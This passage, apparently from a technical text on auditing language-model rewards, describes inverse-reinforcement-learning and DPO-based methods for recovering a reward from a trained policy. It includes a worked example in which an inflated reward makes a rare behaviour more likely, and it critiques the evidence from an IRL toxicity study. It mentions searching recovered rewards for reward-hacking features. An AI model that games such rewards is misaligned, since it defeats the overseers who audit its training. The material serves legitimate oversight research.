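*RewardExplainer* (2026) works with longer answers and trains a separate model to explain a reward model's preferences from how the reward changes when an answer is changed. The explanations suggest possible biases, such as a preference for a superficial feature, and the method then creates training data to correct them. The hand-made grid images served the same purpose, but here a program generates the hypotheses. Someone still has to decide which preferences are biases, because a reward for longer answers may be a fault in one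 application and reasonable in another.

### Recovering the reward behind a language model

An auditor may have the trained policy but not the reward used to train it. If training used a KL penalty with weight $\lambda$ and reached its optimum, the formula behind DPO recovers the reward up to a constant for each prompt. That constant aside, an answer's reward is $\lambda$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before.

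In the earlier example, the learned reward is (2, 1, 3). If the starting policy enters the rooms with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, training with $\lambda = 1$ changes these to about 0.84, 0.13 and 0.03. The trained policy still rarely enters C, so watching it would raise little concern, but C has become about three times as likely. The logarithms of the ratios of trained to starting probabilities are 0.18, −0.82 and 1.18. Adding 1.82 to each gives back 2, 1 and 3, which reveals the inflated reward for C. In practice, training stops short of the optimum, and the policy may have produced some answers too rarely to learn their rewards. The formula is then least reliable for the rare behaviour an auditor would want to check.

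*Beyond Imitation* (2025) extends the idea to models trained only on demonstrations. It shows that supervised fine-tuning is equivalent to a simplified form of IQ-Learn, so the model's log-probability for each token equals a reward plus a shaping term. *IR³* (2026) argues that a reward tied so closely to the policy's own probabilities is hard to decompose. It uses IRL to train a separate reward network on the model's behaviour, then searches that network for features associated with reward hacking.

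Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (*Insights from the Inverse*, 2024) tested how well IRL can recover a known reward. They trained two small language models, with 70 and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text. For each model, they then fitted a new reward that scored the trained model's non-toxic answers above the original model's toxic ones. The recovered rewards classified text as toxic or non-toxic with 84 and 89 percent accuracy. Training new models with the recovered rewards worked about as well as training with the original reward, or better.

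These results are weaker evidence for auditing than they appear. The researchers selected the examples by toxicity, so the examples already contained information about the goal the algorithm was supposed to discover. An auditor looking for an unknown goal would not know how to sort the answers. The recovered rewards also agreed with the toxicity labels slightly better than the original reward did, so they were not exact copies of it. That is an improvement for someone who wants a good toxicity filter, but an auditor needs to find the original reward's mistakes and would miss any that the recovered reward leaves out.
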